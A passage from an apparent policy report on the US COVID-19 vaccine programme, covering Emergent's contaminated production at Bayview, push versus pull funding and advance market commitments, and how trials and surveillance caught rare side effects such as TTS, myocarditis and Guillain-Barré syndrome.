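| Late July 2020 | Emergent starts commercial production of AstraZeneca's vaccine |
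| October–November 2020 | Microbes contaminate seven AstraZeneca batches |
| December 2020 | Microbes and an equipment failure ruin about 30 million Johnson & Johnson doses |
| March 2021 | Tests reveal AstraZeneca's vaccine in a batch of Johnson & Johnson's |
| April 2021 | The government ends AstraZeneca production at the plant and pauses Johnson & Johnson's |
| August 2021 | Johnson & Johnson production resumes |
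| February 2022 | Production stops again |

In June 2021 the House Committee on Oversight and Reform's *Maloney and Clyburn Expand Emergent BioSolutions Investigation* (2021) put the number of doses destroyed at more than 85 million. The count rose to nearly 400 million in May 2022. Poor quality control had ruined about 240 million doses in late 2020 and early 2021 and another 90 million after production resumed, and 60 million AstraZeneca doses had expired in quarantine. In August 2022 the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis's *Chairs Clyburn, Maloney Reveal that Quality Failures by Emergent BioSolutions* (2022) added the remaining 135 million doses made since the restart, for a total of 525 million.

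About 180 million doses made before the pause passed safety tests, and the FDA released them. Emergent's customers had to discard about three-quarters of what the plant had made or started to make. Workers had abandoned some of these batches partway through, so the totals are estimates of how many doses the material would have yielded.

### Whether haste caused the failure

Emergent's quality problems began before the pandemic. In June 2020 Sean Kirk, the executive in charge of manufacturing, told a colleague that he had warned senior management about them "for a few years". He wrote that it was "a huge understatement" to say there was room to improve. The problems also continued after the rush ended. Emergent had a four-month pause in which to correct them, but none of the doses it made afterwards were usable. In early 2022, regulators in Canada, South Africa and the European Union all found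 that the plant still fell short of their standards.

Tight deadlines alone do not explain what happened in Baltimore, because other factories worked to similar deadlines with much better results. Pfizer and Moderna each delivered more than 90 million doses to the government by the end of March 2021.

Haste affected the decision to use Emergent's plant before it was ready. The government awarded the contract a month after two of its agencies found serious faults. In July 2020, BARDA's auditors reported three critical problems, and officials added $30 million to the contract that month to reserve more capacity. Emergent hired quickly and told HHS that most of its temporary employees had little or no pharmaceutical experience. An AstraZeneca manager pointed out that the FDA considered the plant unprepared for commercial production, "and yet we will start commercial manufacture there very soon".

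Making two viral-vector vaccines in one building added the danger of cross-contamination. Johnson & Johnson traced the mix-up to workers who had not decontaminated or disposed of waste properly. In a plant that made only one of the vaccines, poor cleaning could still have let in bacteria, but not the other company's virus.

Some decision-makers may not have known about the warnings. Robert Kadlec, the assistant health secretary for preparedness, told the House investigators that nobody had informed him of the adverse findings before the award or of several later audits. When they showed him the findings, he called them "kind of a big deal". Kadlec had an interest in distancing himself from the contract, but if his account is accurate, inspectors had found the problems and nobody had told a senior official who needed to know.

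### What inspection caught

Inspectors repeatedly found faults at Bayview from April 2020 onwards, as did auditors from both vaccine companies, but production went ahead. Peter Marks, who led the FDA's vaccine division, later said "Shame on us" for assuming that Emergent's experience meant it could make these vaccines well. He also acknowledged that the agency had been somewhat lenient with the company during a visit in February 2021.

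About an hour before the inspectors toured the plant, Emergent employees removed bright yellow tags marking two containers of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine as possibly defective, then put them back that evening. A consultant to Emergent concluded that they had done this to avoid drawing the inspectors' attention. The inspectors still found that the plant was breaking manufacturing rules, but a scheduled tour is a weak check on a company willing to hide evidence.

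Testing the product worked better than the earlier inspections, which failed to prevent the waste. On 5 March 2021 Johnson & Johnson found an abnormal result in a batch made the previous month, and further tests identified AstraZeneca's vaccine in it. The company caught the contamination before releasing the batch, which protected patients.

### Two kinds of loss

A government that pays for manufacturing capacity before trials end should expect to lose money on vaccines that fail. The $2.07 billion committed to Sanofi and GSK's vaccine is largely such a loss. The government was paying to have doses ready if the vaccine succeeded. If each vaccine had a 30% chance of success, the government would lose its money on seven out of ten such investments on average, but it could still be right to make all of them.

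The loss at Emergent was different. Johnson & Johnson's vaccine passed its trial, but about 195 million doses made before the pause were unusable, and each could have vaccinated one person. By the spring of 2021 the United States had ample supplies on order from Pfizer and Moderna, so other countries probably suffered most of the harm. The 60 million AstraZeneca doses are harder to classify. They expired in quarantine because of the plant's problems, but Americans could not have used them anyway without an FDA authorization.

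The government paid Emergent $330 million before HHS cancelled the contract in November 2021. The cancellation avoided another $320 million in payments. AstraZeneca paid Emergent more than $21 million for 18 batches that failed, and Johnson & Johnson spent at least $11 million responding to the contamination. These sums are small compared with the programme's $13 billion, but the spending did not make a vaccine more likely to work.

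Athey and colleagues warn that large bonuses for early delivery can lead companies to sacrifice quality. Officials can limit that risk by barring production until inspectors confirm that a plant has corrected its serious faults. At Bayview, this would have delayed the first batches by weeks or months, but the country would probably have lost few usable doses because the plant discarded most of what it made.

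## Guaranteed purchases and advance market commitments

The government paid for factory space at Emergent before anyone knew whether the vaccines would work. With Pfizer, it instead promised to buy a successful vaccine and left the company to pay for its own trials and factories. The choice between these methods determines who loses money when a vaccine fails. It also affects the total cost, because a company that carries the risk expects a higher price.

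### Who bears the risk

Push funding pays for inputs such as trials and factories. The company keeps the money even if its vaccine fails, so the funder bears the loss. Pull funding pays only for a successful result, so the company bears the loss if its vaccine fails.

In *“No Regrets” Purchasing in a pandemic*, Thornton, Wilson and Gandhi (2022) distinguish two main forms of pull funding, which they say people often confuse. In an advance purchase agreement, a buyer promises to buy a fixed quantity of one company's product at a fixed price, usually only if regulators approve it. In an advance market commitment, the buyer makes its promise to any company whose product meets a stated specification. It may promise to buy a total quantity without dividing it among companies in advance, or to top up the price that other buyers pay.

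A product can also work and find no customers, for instance because the epidemic ends first. The arrangements divide that risk differently.

| Arrangement | Who loses if the product fails | Who loses if it works but nobody needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Push funding | The funder | Mainly the funder, though the company also loses sales |
| Advance purchase agreement | The company | The buyer, which must still pay |
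| Advance market commitment to buy a total quantity | The company | The buyer, though a company can still lose orders to a rival |
| Advance market commitment to top up the price | The company | The company, because the subsidy depends on sales |

Real contracts often mix these arrangements. If a purchase agreement includes an advance payment that the company keeps even when its product fails, that payment is push funding.

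### Kremer's proposal

The economist Michael Kremer first proposed advance market commitments in 2000, according to Gavi, an international partnership that helps poorer countries obtain vaccines. He and Rachel Glennerster developed the idea in a 2004 book as a way to encourage research on diseases such as malaria, which mainly affect countries that cannot pay much for a vaccine.

Kremer wanted to solve a hold-up problem. A company has to pay for years of research and a factory before it sells any doses. Once it has spent that money, a government can press for a price that barely covers the cost of making each dose, and the company is better off accepting than selling nothing. A company that foresees this may not invest. In *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines*, Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2022) modelled the solution, in which a donor commits to a subsidy before the company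 invests. In return, the company agrees to keep its price close to the cost of production.

The Center for Global Development, a research institute in Washington, ran a working group on the proposal from 2003 to 2005. Two of its 24 members declined to sign the final report. One was Donald Light, a professor of comparative health care, who became a persistent critic.

### The pneumococcal commitment

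Donors first tried the idea with vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. The World Health Organization (WHO) estimated that the bacterium was killing more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. In 2007 Canada, Italy, Norway, Russia, the United Kingdom and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion, and the programme began under Gavi's supervision in 2009.

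Companies competed for ten-year contracts to supply 73 countries at no more than $3.50 a dose. Planners expected those countries to need 200 million doses a year, and each company secured a share of the fund equal to the share of those doses it promised to supply. In 2010, GSK and Pfizer each promised 30 million doses a year, which secured each of them 15% of the fund, or $225 million. The fund paid this as an extra $3.50 on each early dose, bringing the total to $7, until the money ran out. At that rate, $225 million covers about 64 million doses, or 21% of the 300 million in each contract.

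The donors tied each company's share to the capacity it promised because, with a simple subsidy per dose, a company without competitors could build a small factory and still collect the whole fund, only more slowly (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020, *Advance Market Commitments*).

By 2016, 60 of the 73 countries were using the vaccine, and annual deliveries exceeded 160 million doses. Kremer and colleagues credit the vaccine with saving about 700,000 lives, at a cost of $83 for each year of healthy life gained. By these figures, the vaccine was worth buying, but the commitment's contribution is unknown because nobody knows how soon or at what price the vaccine would have reached these countries without it.

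The best available comparison is with rotavirus vaccine, which Gavi supported over a similar period without such a commitment. Kremer and colleagues found that pneumococcal coverage in Gavi's countries caught up with the world average almost five years faster than rotavirus coverage did. At the rotavirus pace, 67 million fewer infants would have received the pneumococcal vaccine. But the two vaccines differed in other ways. WHO had strongly recommended pneumococcal vaccination before the commitment began, and other programmes were promoting it, so Gavi's *Pneumococcal AMC outcomes and impact evaluation* does not attribute the results to the commitment alone. Kremer and his co-authors had also helped design the programme they assessed.

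The final evaluation of the commitment, published by Gavi, found no evidence that it sped up the development of new vaccines, although it did encourage companies to offer multi-dose vials, which lowered costs. *Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment (AMC)* (2020), from the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières, argues that the donors chose the wrong disease for accelerating research. One pneumococcal vaccine had been on the market since 2000, and others were already in late trials.

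MSF also objected to the price. Pfizer and GSK received 82% of the fund, and over a decade they lowered their prices by only about 15%. Light (2011), in *Saving the pneumococcal AMC and GAVI*, called the arrangement a costly "surplus contract" and blamed it for much of Gavi's funding shortfall. Kremer and colleagues reply that offering too little is a worse mistake than offering too much, because children go without the vaccine if companies refuse. They calculate that $3.50 was a better offer than $2 if the lower price carried at least a 4% risk of refusal, though that threshold depends on what else donors could have done with the savings.

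That argument justifies paying somewhat more, but a buyer who knows nothing about the companies' costs could use it to justify almost any price. Both companies later continued to supply the vaccine at $2.90, and Kremer and colleagues accept that at least one would probably have taken less from the start. So MSF's recommendation that buyers demand cost information is sensible, even if the programme was worth its price.

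Supply also fell short, by up to 29 million doses between 2012 and 2014 according to MSF, which delayed the vaccine's introduction in 23 countries. MSF says the companies built only enough capacity to meet their contracts, which were based on forecasts that were too low. Shortages were worse for rotavirus vaccine, which had no such commitment, so the commitment probably did increase capacity. Capacity was the main obstacle for a vaccine so close to completion.

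### Pfizer's contract and Moderna's

In July 2020 Pfizer agreed to supply the US government with 100 million doses for $1.95 billion, or $19.50 a dose. The government would pay only after the FDA had authorized the vaccine and as Pfizer delivered it, so it would have owed nothing if the vaccine had failed.

Moderna's contracts mixed push and pull funding. Bown lists $955 million in federal awards between April and July 2020 for developing the vaccine, making trial doses and running Phase 3. The August contract for 100 million doses set a price of $12.25 a dose, plus $3 if the FDA authorized the vaccine by 31 January 2021, which it did six weeks before the deadline.

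| | Pfizer | Moderna |
|---|---|---|
| Federal awards for development | None | $955 million |
| First 100 million doses | $1.95 billion | $1.525 billion, including the bonus |
| Second 100 million doses | $2.01 billion | $1.67 billion |
| Average cost per dose, including development | About $19.80 | About $20.70 |

The government paid about the same per dose under both arrangements, not counting NIH's own research on Moderna's vaccine. If both vaccines had failed, it would have lost nothing on Pfizer's, but on Moderna's it would have lost most or all of the $955 million, plus whatever it owed for manufacturing.

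This does not mean the government should have offered every company Pfizer's terms. Pfizer could pay for a large trial and three factories from its own funds, whereas Moderna had never sold a product. Pfizer's partner BioNTech also received €475 million from the German government and the European Union for trials and factories, so European taxpayers carried some of the risk that American taxpayers avoided. The American government also gave up some oversight. GAO found that the government knew less about Pfizer's progress than about the other companies', partly because the contract did not allow it to station an official in a Pfizer factory.

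The other companies in the programme had mixed contracts like Moderna's. Ahuja and colleagues describe the deals that governments signed in 2020 as primarily push funding. The purchase guarantees probably added little to companies' expected profits, because any company with a successful vaccine could expect to find buyers at a similar or higher price. But the guarantees made investment safer, since demand might have collapsed if the pandemic had faded.

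### Why pull funding can cost more

Ahuja and colleagues argue that governments in a pandemic should rely mainly on push funding. Suppose a company must spend C to build a factory, and its vaccine has a probability p of success. If the company receives a prize R only when the vaccine succeeds, the prize is worth pR to it on average. To break even, the company needs a prize of at least C/p, which grows as the chance of success falls.

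Now suppose that three companies each need $500 million, and that their vaccines have an 80%, 50% and 20% chance of success. If the government knew those chances, it could offer each company a different prize, and its expected payment to each would be $500 million, the same as with push funding. But companies usually know more about their own prospects than the government does, and each has a reason to claim that its vaccine is unlikely to succeed. If the government has to offer everyone the same prize and wants all three to take part, the prize must be large enough to attract the company with the lowest chance of success.

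| Chance of success | Smallest prize the company would accept | Expected payment if the prize is $2.5 billion | Company's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | $625 million | $2 billion | $1.5 billion |
| 50% | $1 billion | $1.25 billion | $750 million |
| 20% | $2.5 billion | $500 million | None |
| All three | | $3.75 billion | $2.25 billion |

Paying the companies' costs directly would cost the government $1.5 billion. The single prize costs $3.75 billion on average, and the extra $2.25 billion goes to the two companies that would have taken part for less. The gap would be wider if companies wanted to do more than break even. Ahuja and colleagues assume that a company wants expected revenue of 1.5 times its expected cost, which would raise the government's expected payment to $5.6 billion.

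Pull funding therefore makes a varied portfolio expensive. If the vaccines succeed or fail independently, the first two give a 90% chance of at least one success, and the third raises it to 92%. Adding the third costs $500 million with push funding but $2.45 billion with a single prize, because the government must also raise the prize for the other two from $1 billion to $2.5 billion. With the single prize, the third vaccine would be worth including only if a success was worth more than about $120 billion, compared with $25 billion under push funding.

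The argument depends on the government being able to check what a factory costs. *An Optimal Mechanism to Fund the Development of Vaccines Against Emerging Epidemics* (Snyder, Hoyt and Gouglas, 2022) assumes instead that companies know their costs and the funder does not. Promising to reimburse costs then gives companies a reason to inflate them, perhaps by charging the government for unrelated work. In a survey of vaccine suppliers, the cost of a late-stage trial and a moderate stockpile averaged about $240 million, with a standard deviation of $120 million, so a funder could easily misjudge what a particular company needs.

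Snyder and colleagues propose an auction instead. Companies bid the cost they would need to cover, and the funder chooses the lowest bidders. The lowest losing bid sets the award for all the winners, unless it exceeds a limit the funder has calculated in advance. A company cannot raise its award by exaggerating its cost, and it risks losing its place if it tries. The funder accepts more bidders when a vaccine would be more valuable. It might accept one or two in a small epidemic, but in a pandemic it would almost certainly accept every available company.

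Neither assumption fits a real pandemic exactly, since governments know something about both costs and prospects. In mid-2020 Ahuja and colleagues recommended that governments pay 85% of the cost of capacity as push funding and let companies recover the rest through a bonus on early doses. A company with no realistic chance of success would lose its 15%, so it would have reason to stay out.

Athey and colleagues calculated the cost of this compromise for five candidates, each with capacity for a billion courses a year. The fifth candidate had an 18.4% chance of success, so the bonus had to be $33 a course. The total averaged $53.2 billion, compared with $50 billion for push funding alone. For 15 candidates, the bonus doubled to $66 because the least promising had only a 9.2% chance of success, and the total rose to $177 billion, compared with $150 billion for push funding alone.

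### When pull funding works better

The case for push funding is weaker in early research. A government can estimate the price of a factory, but it is much harder to estimate the cost of discovering a malaria vaccine or predict which laboratory is most likely to do it. If it funds the wrong teams, it may pay for years of work without getting a vaccine. Ahuja and colleagues say pull funding suits this situation because only companies that believe they can succeed will spend their own money. It can also attract companies the government would not have thought to approach.

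Light (2005) disputed this in *Making Practical Markets for Vaccines*. He cited the economist Amy Finkelstein's finding that an extra dollar of expected annual vaccine revenue led companies to spend only six cents more a year on research and development, mostly to test vaccines they had already discovered. Light also argued that a prize encourages scientists to keep secrets from one another, and that only large companies can afford to wait a decade or more for payment. He preferred to fund promising research directly and use purchase commitments for vaccines that already existed.

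The pneumococcal results fit Light's prediction, since companies expanded supply but did not speed up research. But they are a weak test of Kremer's original idea because the vaccines were already far advanced when the programme began. It remains uncertain how well a large purchase commitment would work for a vaccine that nobody yet knows how to make.

Light had good reason to say that setting a price years in advance is difficult. The working group had suggested $15 a course and a total of about $3 billion, which might have been far too much or too little by the time a vaccine arrived. A later proposal for tuberculosis drugs, *Market-driven, value-based, advance commitment (MVAC)*, would base the price on a drug's assessed health benefit and on what each country could afford. Nobody would have to guess the cost of research, but companies would know less about how much they could earn.

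### What a purchase guarantee needs

A purchase guarantee needs a specification that someone other than the company can check. In 2015–16 the UN children's agency, UNICEF, offered purchase agreements to several developers of rapid tests for the Zika virus. It would buy only tests that reached set levels of accuracy in outside laboratories. Three tests from two manufacturers passed, and UNICEF committed to buying about 1.2 million units. For COVID-19 vaccines, the FDA's decision served as the outside check. A prize for AI safety results would need an equally reliable check.

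The specification also has to stay fixed. Light criticised the working group's draft contract for letting a small committee lower the minimum standard for a vaccine after the buyer had made its promise. Some flexibility is useful when nobody can foresee what a good vaccine will look like, but a company with a mediocre product would have a strong incentive to lobby the committee to lower the standard.

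Companies must also believe that the buyer will pay. As the H1N1 influenza pandemic of 2009–10 waned, some governments withdrew funding and left companies with costs they could not recover. Bown suggests that this may have made companies more reluctant to invest in 2020. The United States seems to have kept its promises to AstraZeneca, Novavax and Sanofi even though the FDA had not authorized any of their vaccines by the end of 2021. This should make its next offer more credible. Keeping such promises can be expensive. UNICEF agreed to buy Zika tests, but no large outbreak followed and there was little demand for them.

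Rewarding speed is harder, because a company can often finish sooner by doing the work badly. Moderna could earn its $300 million bonus only if the FDA accepted its evidence by the deadline, so it could not collect the money by skipping part of the trial. This kind of bonus is safe only while the regulator is free to reject the evidence.

The bonus was tiny compared with the value of an earlier vaccine. Ahuja and colleagues advise against bonuses large enough to reflect that value, since companies do not control how fast volunteers fall ill or whether a safety scare pauses a trial. They recommend that governments pay for capacity and attach the bonus to early deliveries, because a company has more control over when its factory is ready.

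Athey and colleagues add that governments should order production capacity instead of a set number of doses. An order for doses gives a company little reason to build more capacity, and a country that pays to move up the queue pushes others back. If a government pays for an additional production line, it gets the first doses from that line, and other countries can use it afterwards.

### COVAX

Poorer countries had this problem in 2021. Gavi, WHO and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine research, had set up COVAX in 2020 to buy vaccines for the whole world. Donors paid for doses for 92 lower-income countries through a fund called the COVAX Advance Market Commitment.

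Thornton and colleagues point out that COVAX's "advance market commitment" was really a set of advance purchase agreements with individual companies. It took the name partly because donors knew the term from the pneumococcal programme, and some already had a budget line for it. The difference mattered because the pneumococcal donors had faced little competition for doses, while COVAX was bidding against rich countries for the same scarce supply.

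Rich countries had mostly made their own deals first. By August 2020, before any large trial had reported, some had ordered about five doses for every resident. This was a reasonable precaution for each country because most candidates were expected to fail, but together these orders put rich countries ahead of others for the first doses. In the model by Ahuja and colleagues, rich countries would do much worse in a global scheme that shared vaccines by population than by buying separately, even with only five candidates to choose from. COVAX could not force them to join on those terms.

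COVAX planned to deliver 2 billion doses in 2021 but delivered its billionth only in January 2022. It had less money than its competitors and received it later. India also halted most vaccine exports in spring 2021, which cut off supply from the Serum Institute, one of COVAX's main suppliers. By June 2022, 54% of people in lower-middle-income countries had completed a first course of vaccination, compared with 13% in low-income countries.

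More money at the right time would have helped. Castillo and colleagues estimated in early 2021 that capacity for another billion courses a year could help low-income countries finish vaccinating up to ten months sooner. Athey and colleagues later became less sure, because coverage there levelled off even after supplies improved. But they add that late deliveries may have reduced demand, since more people might have accepted a vaccine in 2021, when the disease seemed more threatening.

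### Programmes since the pandemic

Gavi's African Vaccine Manufacturing Accelerator, a pull-funding programme launched in 2024, offers up to $1.2 billion over ten years to companies that make vaccines in Africa. It pays them when WHO approves a vaccine and again for doses they sell through Gavi's tenders, so a company that builds a factory but never gets a vaccine approved receives nothing.

Frontier, a fund that the payments company Stripe and several other firms started in 2022, initially promised to spend $925 million by 2030 on removing carbon dioxide from the air. It pays established suppliers after they have removed the carbon but pays some younger companies in advance because they could not otherwise afford to build anything. Paying in advance partly answers Light's objection that pull funding shuts out small firms, but it moves some of the risk back to the buyer.

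England's National Health Service pays a fixed annual fee for certain antibiotics, regardless of how much it uses. Doctors keep new antibiotics in reserve to keep bacteria from becoming resistant, so a company paid by the dose would earn very little from a drug used correctly.

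## Rare side effects that the trials could not detect

Most of the purchase contracts depended on the FDA's decisions, and the FDA relied on trials that gave each vaccine to at most a few tens of thousands of people. Hundreds of millions of people then took the vaccines, and doctors found three serious side effects: blood clots with low platelets, inflammation of the heart, and a nerve disorder called Guillain-Barré syndrome. Slower trials of the same size would almost certainly have missed all three too.

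### What a trial can detect

If a vaccine harms a fraction p of the people who take it, a trial that vaccinates n people has a 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ chance of including at least one case. The same formula gave the chance of at least one successful candidate.

Pfizer monitored 21,720 vaccinated people, according to *COVID-19 vaccination and venous thromboembolism risk in older veterans*. In a group that size, a harm that affects one person in 1,000 is almost certain to appear. The chance of seeing at least one case is 89% for a harm that affects one person in 10,000, 20% for one in 100,000 and 2% for one in a million.

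If none of the n people vaccinated in a trial suffers a particular harm, the trial still sets an upper limit on the risk per person, p. The limit is the value of p at which the chance of seeing no cases falls to 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For Pfizer's trial, with 21,720 people vaccinated, the limit is about 1 in 7,200. For Moderna's, with 15,185, it is about 1 in 5,100. A harm that affects one person in 10,000 could therefore be missed by either trial, yet it would cause 20,000 cases among 200 million people. The same calculation applies to any test for rare failures, including failures of AI systems.

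The limit is much weaker for particular groups. If a trial vaccinates 1,500 young men and none of them has a certain side effect, the result rules out only rates above 1 in 500 in that group. The result also covers only side effects that appear while investigators are still following the volunteers.

A case of illness after vaccination is weak evidence that the vaccine caused it, because people also fall ill without being vaccinated. Between 53 and 162 people in every 100,000 have a blood clot in the lungs each year, so two to six of Pfizer's vaccinated volunteers might have had one in two months by coincidence. Investigators need a background rate or a placebo group to judge whether there are more cases than expected. If an illness normally affects one person in 100,000 during a trial, the trial would need more than two million people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that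 the vaccine doubled the risk.

### How surveillance works

Health agencies look for rarer harms after authorization, when far more people have taken the vaccine. In the United States, the first warning usually comes from the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which the FDA runs with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Anyone can send a report, but the emergency authorizations required vaccination providers to report serious illnesses and deaths, even if they saw no link to the vaccine.

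VAERS helps detect unusual illnesses but measures their risk poorly, because many cases go unreported, publicity produces bursts of reports, and there is no unvaccinated group for comparison. Researchers therefore use medical records to check possible side effects found through VAERS. The Vaccine Safety Datalink, a network of American health-care organisations, has records of who received each vaccine, so researchers can compare the rate of an illness after vaccination with its usual rate.

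### Clots with low platelets

Patients with thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome (TTS) have blood clots, often in the veins that drain the brain, and too few platelets, the cell fragments that help blood to clot. TTS resembles a rare reaction to heparin, a common treatment for clots, so doctors who do not recognise it may wrongly give the patient heparin.

Americans began receiving Johnson & Johnson's vaccine in early March 2021. On 13 April the CDC and FDA recommended pausing its use after six reports of clots in the brain with low platelets. The review that followed found 15 cases of thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome (blood clots with low platelets) among about 8 million doses, according to MacNeil, Su and colleagues (2021) in *Updated Recommendations from the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices*. All 15 patients were women, and 13 were under 50. Their symptoms began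 6 to 15 days after vaccination, and three had died by the time of the review. The rate was 7.0 cases per million doses among women aged 18 to 49, and 11.8 per million among those in their thirties.

One man in Johnson & Johnson's Phase 3 trial developed blood clots in the brain with low platelets, a condition now called thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome (TTS). A single case could not show that the vaccine was responsible. At the rate later found in the American population, a trial with 20,000 to 30,000 vaccinated people had only a 7% to 10% chance of including a case.

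On 23 April the CDC's advisory committee voted 10–4 to resume vaccinating all adults, with a warning about clots. It relied partly on estimates of what a million doses would do over one month:

| Group | COVID-19 hospital admissions prevented | COVID-19 deaths prevented | TTS cases expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women aged 18–49 | 297 | 6 | 7 |
| Women aged 50 or over | 2,454 | 394 | 1 |
| Men aged 18–49 | 272 | 6 | 1 |
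| Men aged 50 or over | 2,821 | 471 | 0 |

The case for resuming was very strong for older people but much weaker for younger women. These estimates also compare the vaccine with no vaccine, but a woman of 35 who could get Pfizer's or Moderna's instead had little reason to accept the risk. The four members who voted no wanted a stronger warning for women under 50.

The pause gave officials time to tell doctors to avoid heparin, but it damaged the vaccine's reputation. The share of adults willing to take it fell from 49% to 19%. Surveys gave conflicting results on whether the pause also made people less willing to take other vaccines.

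The first count of cases was too low. *Use of the Janssen (Johnson & Johnson) COVID-19 Vaccine*, the committee's December 2021 update, reports TTS in 54 people vaccinated by the end of August, 39 of them before the pause. The rate before the pause was therefore almost five per million doses, compared with the 1.9 per million the committee had seen in April. Seventeen of the 54 were men, although the April review had found no cases in men outside the trial.

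By June 2022 the United States had recorded 60 cases and nine deaths among more than 17 million people, or 3.5 cases per million first doses, according to *Activation of coagulation and proinflammatory pathways in thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome*. South Africa found only two cases, both mild, among more than 9.5 million people. The reason for the difference is unclear. In December 2021 the CDC's committee recommended the mRNA vaccines over Johnson & Johnson's. The FDA restricted use of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine in May 2022 and withdrew its authorization in June 2023 at the company's request.

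AstraZeneca's vaccine, which also uses a viral vector, carried a higher reported risk. British regulators had received 79 reports of the clots by the end of March 2021, after about 20 million doses. In early April the European Medicines Agency listed the clots as a very rare side effect, and Britain advised offering adults under 30 a different vaccine. By September, Britain had recorded 14.9 cases per million first doses and 1.9 per million second doses, according to *Thrombotic and Thromboembolic Complications After Vaccination Against COVID-19*. About 17% of the patients died.

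### Inflammation of the heart

Myocarditis is inflammation of the heart muscle, and pericarditis is inflammation of the lining around it. An early report from Israel described six men (median age 23) who developed myocarditis after Pfizer's vaccine, five of them after the second dose. By 11 June 2021, Americans had received about 296 million doses of mRNA vaccine and VAERS had received 1,226 reports of myocarditis, according to *Myocardial infarction or myocarditis*. The CDC had confirmed 323 reports of myocarditis or pericarditis. On 25 June, the FDA added a warning to both mRNA vaccines, six months after first authorizing them.

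The risk depends heavily on age, sex and dose. The second-dose rates below come from *SARS-CoV-2 Related Myocarditis*, and the booster rates come from *Safety Monitoring of COVID-19 Vaccine Booster Doses Among Adults*.

| Group | Dose | Reported cases per million doses |
|---|---|---|
| Boys in their mid to late teens | Second | 106 |
| Men and boys under 30 | Second | About 40 |
| Women and girls under 30 | Second | 4.2 |
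| Men aged 30 or over | Second | 2.4 |
| Women aged 30 or over | Second | 1.0 |
| Men aged 18–24 | Moderna booster | 8.7 |
| Men aged 18–24 | Pfizer booster | 4.1 |

Some of these figures include pericarditis, and all of them depend on somebody reporting the case. The FDA (2025) avoided that problem by using insurance records. It estimated that the vaccines for the 2023–24 season were followed by about 27 cases of myocarditis or pericarditis per million doses in males aged 12 to 24, and 8 per million in everyone under 65. These rates are unadjusted, so they include some cases that would have happened anyway.

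Most patients recover, but full recovery can be slow. In a partly FDA-funded study of about 300 patients, heart scans often still showed signs of injury about five months after vaccination. Nobody yet knows whether those signs predict later heart trouble. The FDA has required both companies to study the long-term effects.

COVID-19 itself can also inflame the heart. *Unvaccinated COVID-19 Infection Tied to Higher Myocarditis Risk* (McCrear, 2026) reports on a study of four million people in which unvaccinated children and young adults who caught the virus had higher rates of myocarditis, pericarditis and death than those who had Pfizer's vaccine and did not catch it. This supports vaccination for someone who is likely to be infected for the first time. It is less informative for a healthy teenager who has already had COVID-19, because the study's vaccinated group had avoided infection.

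### Guillain-Barré syndrome

In Guillain-Barré syndrome, the immune system attacks the nerves, causing weakness and sometimes paralysis. In July 2021 the FDA added a warning about the syndrome to Johnson & Johnson's vaccine, after about 100 preliminary reports of it among 12.5 million doses.

Researchers then confirmed the link in medical records. In the three weeks after Johnson & Johnson's vaccine, Guillain-Barré syndrome occurred at a rate of 32.4 cases per 100,000 person-years, according to *Incidence of Guillain-Barré Syndrome After COVID-19 Vaccination in the Vaccine Safety Datalink*. Over three weeks, that comes to about 19 cases per million doses. After mRNA vaccines, the rate was 1.3 per 100,000 person-years, no different from the background rate.

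Data from the reporting system showed a similar pattern. Abara, Gee and colleagues (2023), in *Reports of Guillain-Barré Syndrome After COVID-19 Vaccination in the United States*, compared reports following 488 million doses with background rates. They found more cases than expected after Johnson & Johnson's vaccine but not after the mRNA vaccines. The reporting rate was 9 to 12 times higher for Johnson & Johnson's vaccine than for the mRNA vaccines.

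SARS-CoV-2 infection can also cause Guillain–Barré syndrome. *Incidence of Guillain–Barré Syndrome Following COVID-19 Vaccination and SARS-CoV-2 Infection* reports 2.20 cases per 100,000 infections and 0.67 per 100,000 vaccine doses in the Valencia region of Spain.

### Whether speed caused the miss

A trial can miss a harm because it has too few volunteers or because it ends too soon. Only the second problem has much to do with speed, though the programme's critics often treat the two as the same.

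The three side effects appear soon after vaccination. The first 15 Americans with TTS fell ill within 15 days, most cases of myocarditis begin within a week, and the excess of Guillain-Barré cases appeared within three weeks. These periods all fall within the two months of follow-up that the FDA required, so following the same volunteers for six months or two years would have added almost no cases.

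More volunteers would have helped, but the trials would have needed an enormous number of them. The table uses the rule of three to show how many people a trial would have to vaccinate for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case.

| Harm | Cases per million doses | Vaccinated people needed |
|---|---|---|
| TTS after Johnson & Johnson's vaccine | 3.5 | 850,000 |
| TTS after AstraZeneca's first dose | 14.9 | 200,000 |
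| Guillain-Barré syndrome after Johnson & Johnson's vaccine | 19 | 160,000 |
| Myocarditis in men and boys under 30, second dose | 40 | 75,000, all male and under 30 |
| Myocarditis in boys in their mid to late teens, second dose | 106 | 28,000, all boys of that age |

Vaccine trials run at a normal pace are not large enough to detect these side effects either, and Warp Speed's trials were already bigger than most. To detect myocarditis in teenage boys, Pfizer would have needed more boys than the total number of people it vaccinated in its main trial. *Vascular thrombosis after single dose Ad26.COV2.S vaccine in healthcare workers* describes a South African study of 477,234 vaccinated health workers. Even a group that large would include fewer than two cases of TTS at the American rate.

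Speed did matter in other ways, because doctors need time to diagnose and report a new side effect, and a fast rollout exposes more people in the meantime. Six cases triggered the American pause, but 39 people vaccinated before the pause eventually developed TTS. With a slower rollout, fewer vaccinated people would have fallen ill after the first six cases were reported, but those six cases would also have taken longer to appear.

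The rush may also have made myocarditis more common than it had to be. Moderna chose its 100 µg dose before properly comparing it with 50 µg, and both companies tested only gaps of three or four weeks between doses. In a 2025 memo to FDA staff, Vinay Prasad, then head of the agency's vaccine division, complained that officials had not quickly tried lower doses or longer gaps. The booster figures are consistent with his argument, since boosters came months after the second dose and Moderna's contained 50 µg. But they are weak evidence, because people who had a bad reaction to an earlier dose were less likely to get another.

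The trials' follow-up was also too short to detect a harm that takes a year to appear, and the companies soon lost the placebo groups that could have revealed one. More than five years of surveillance has not established a common delayed harm, but surveillance is poor at detecting a small rise in an illness that is already common, such as heart disease in older people.

### The case for longer or larger trials

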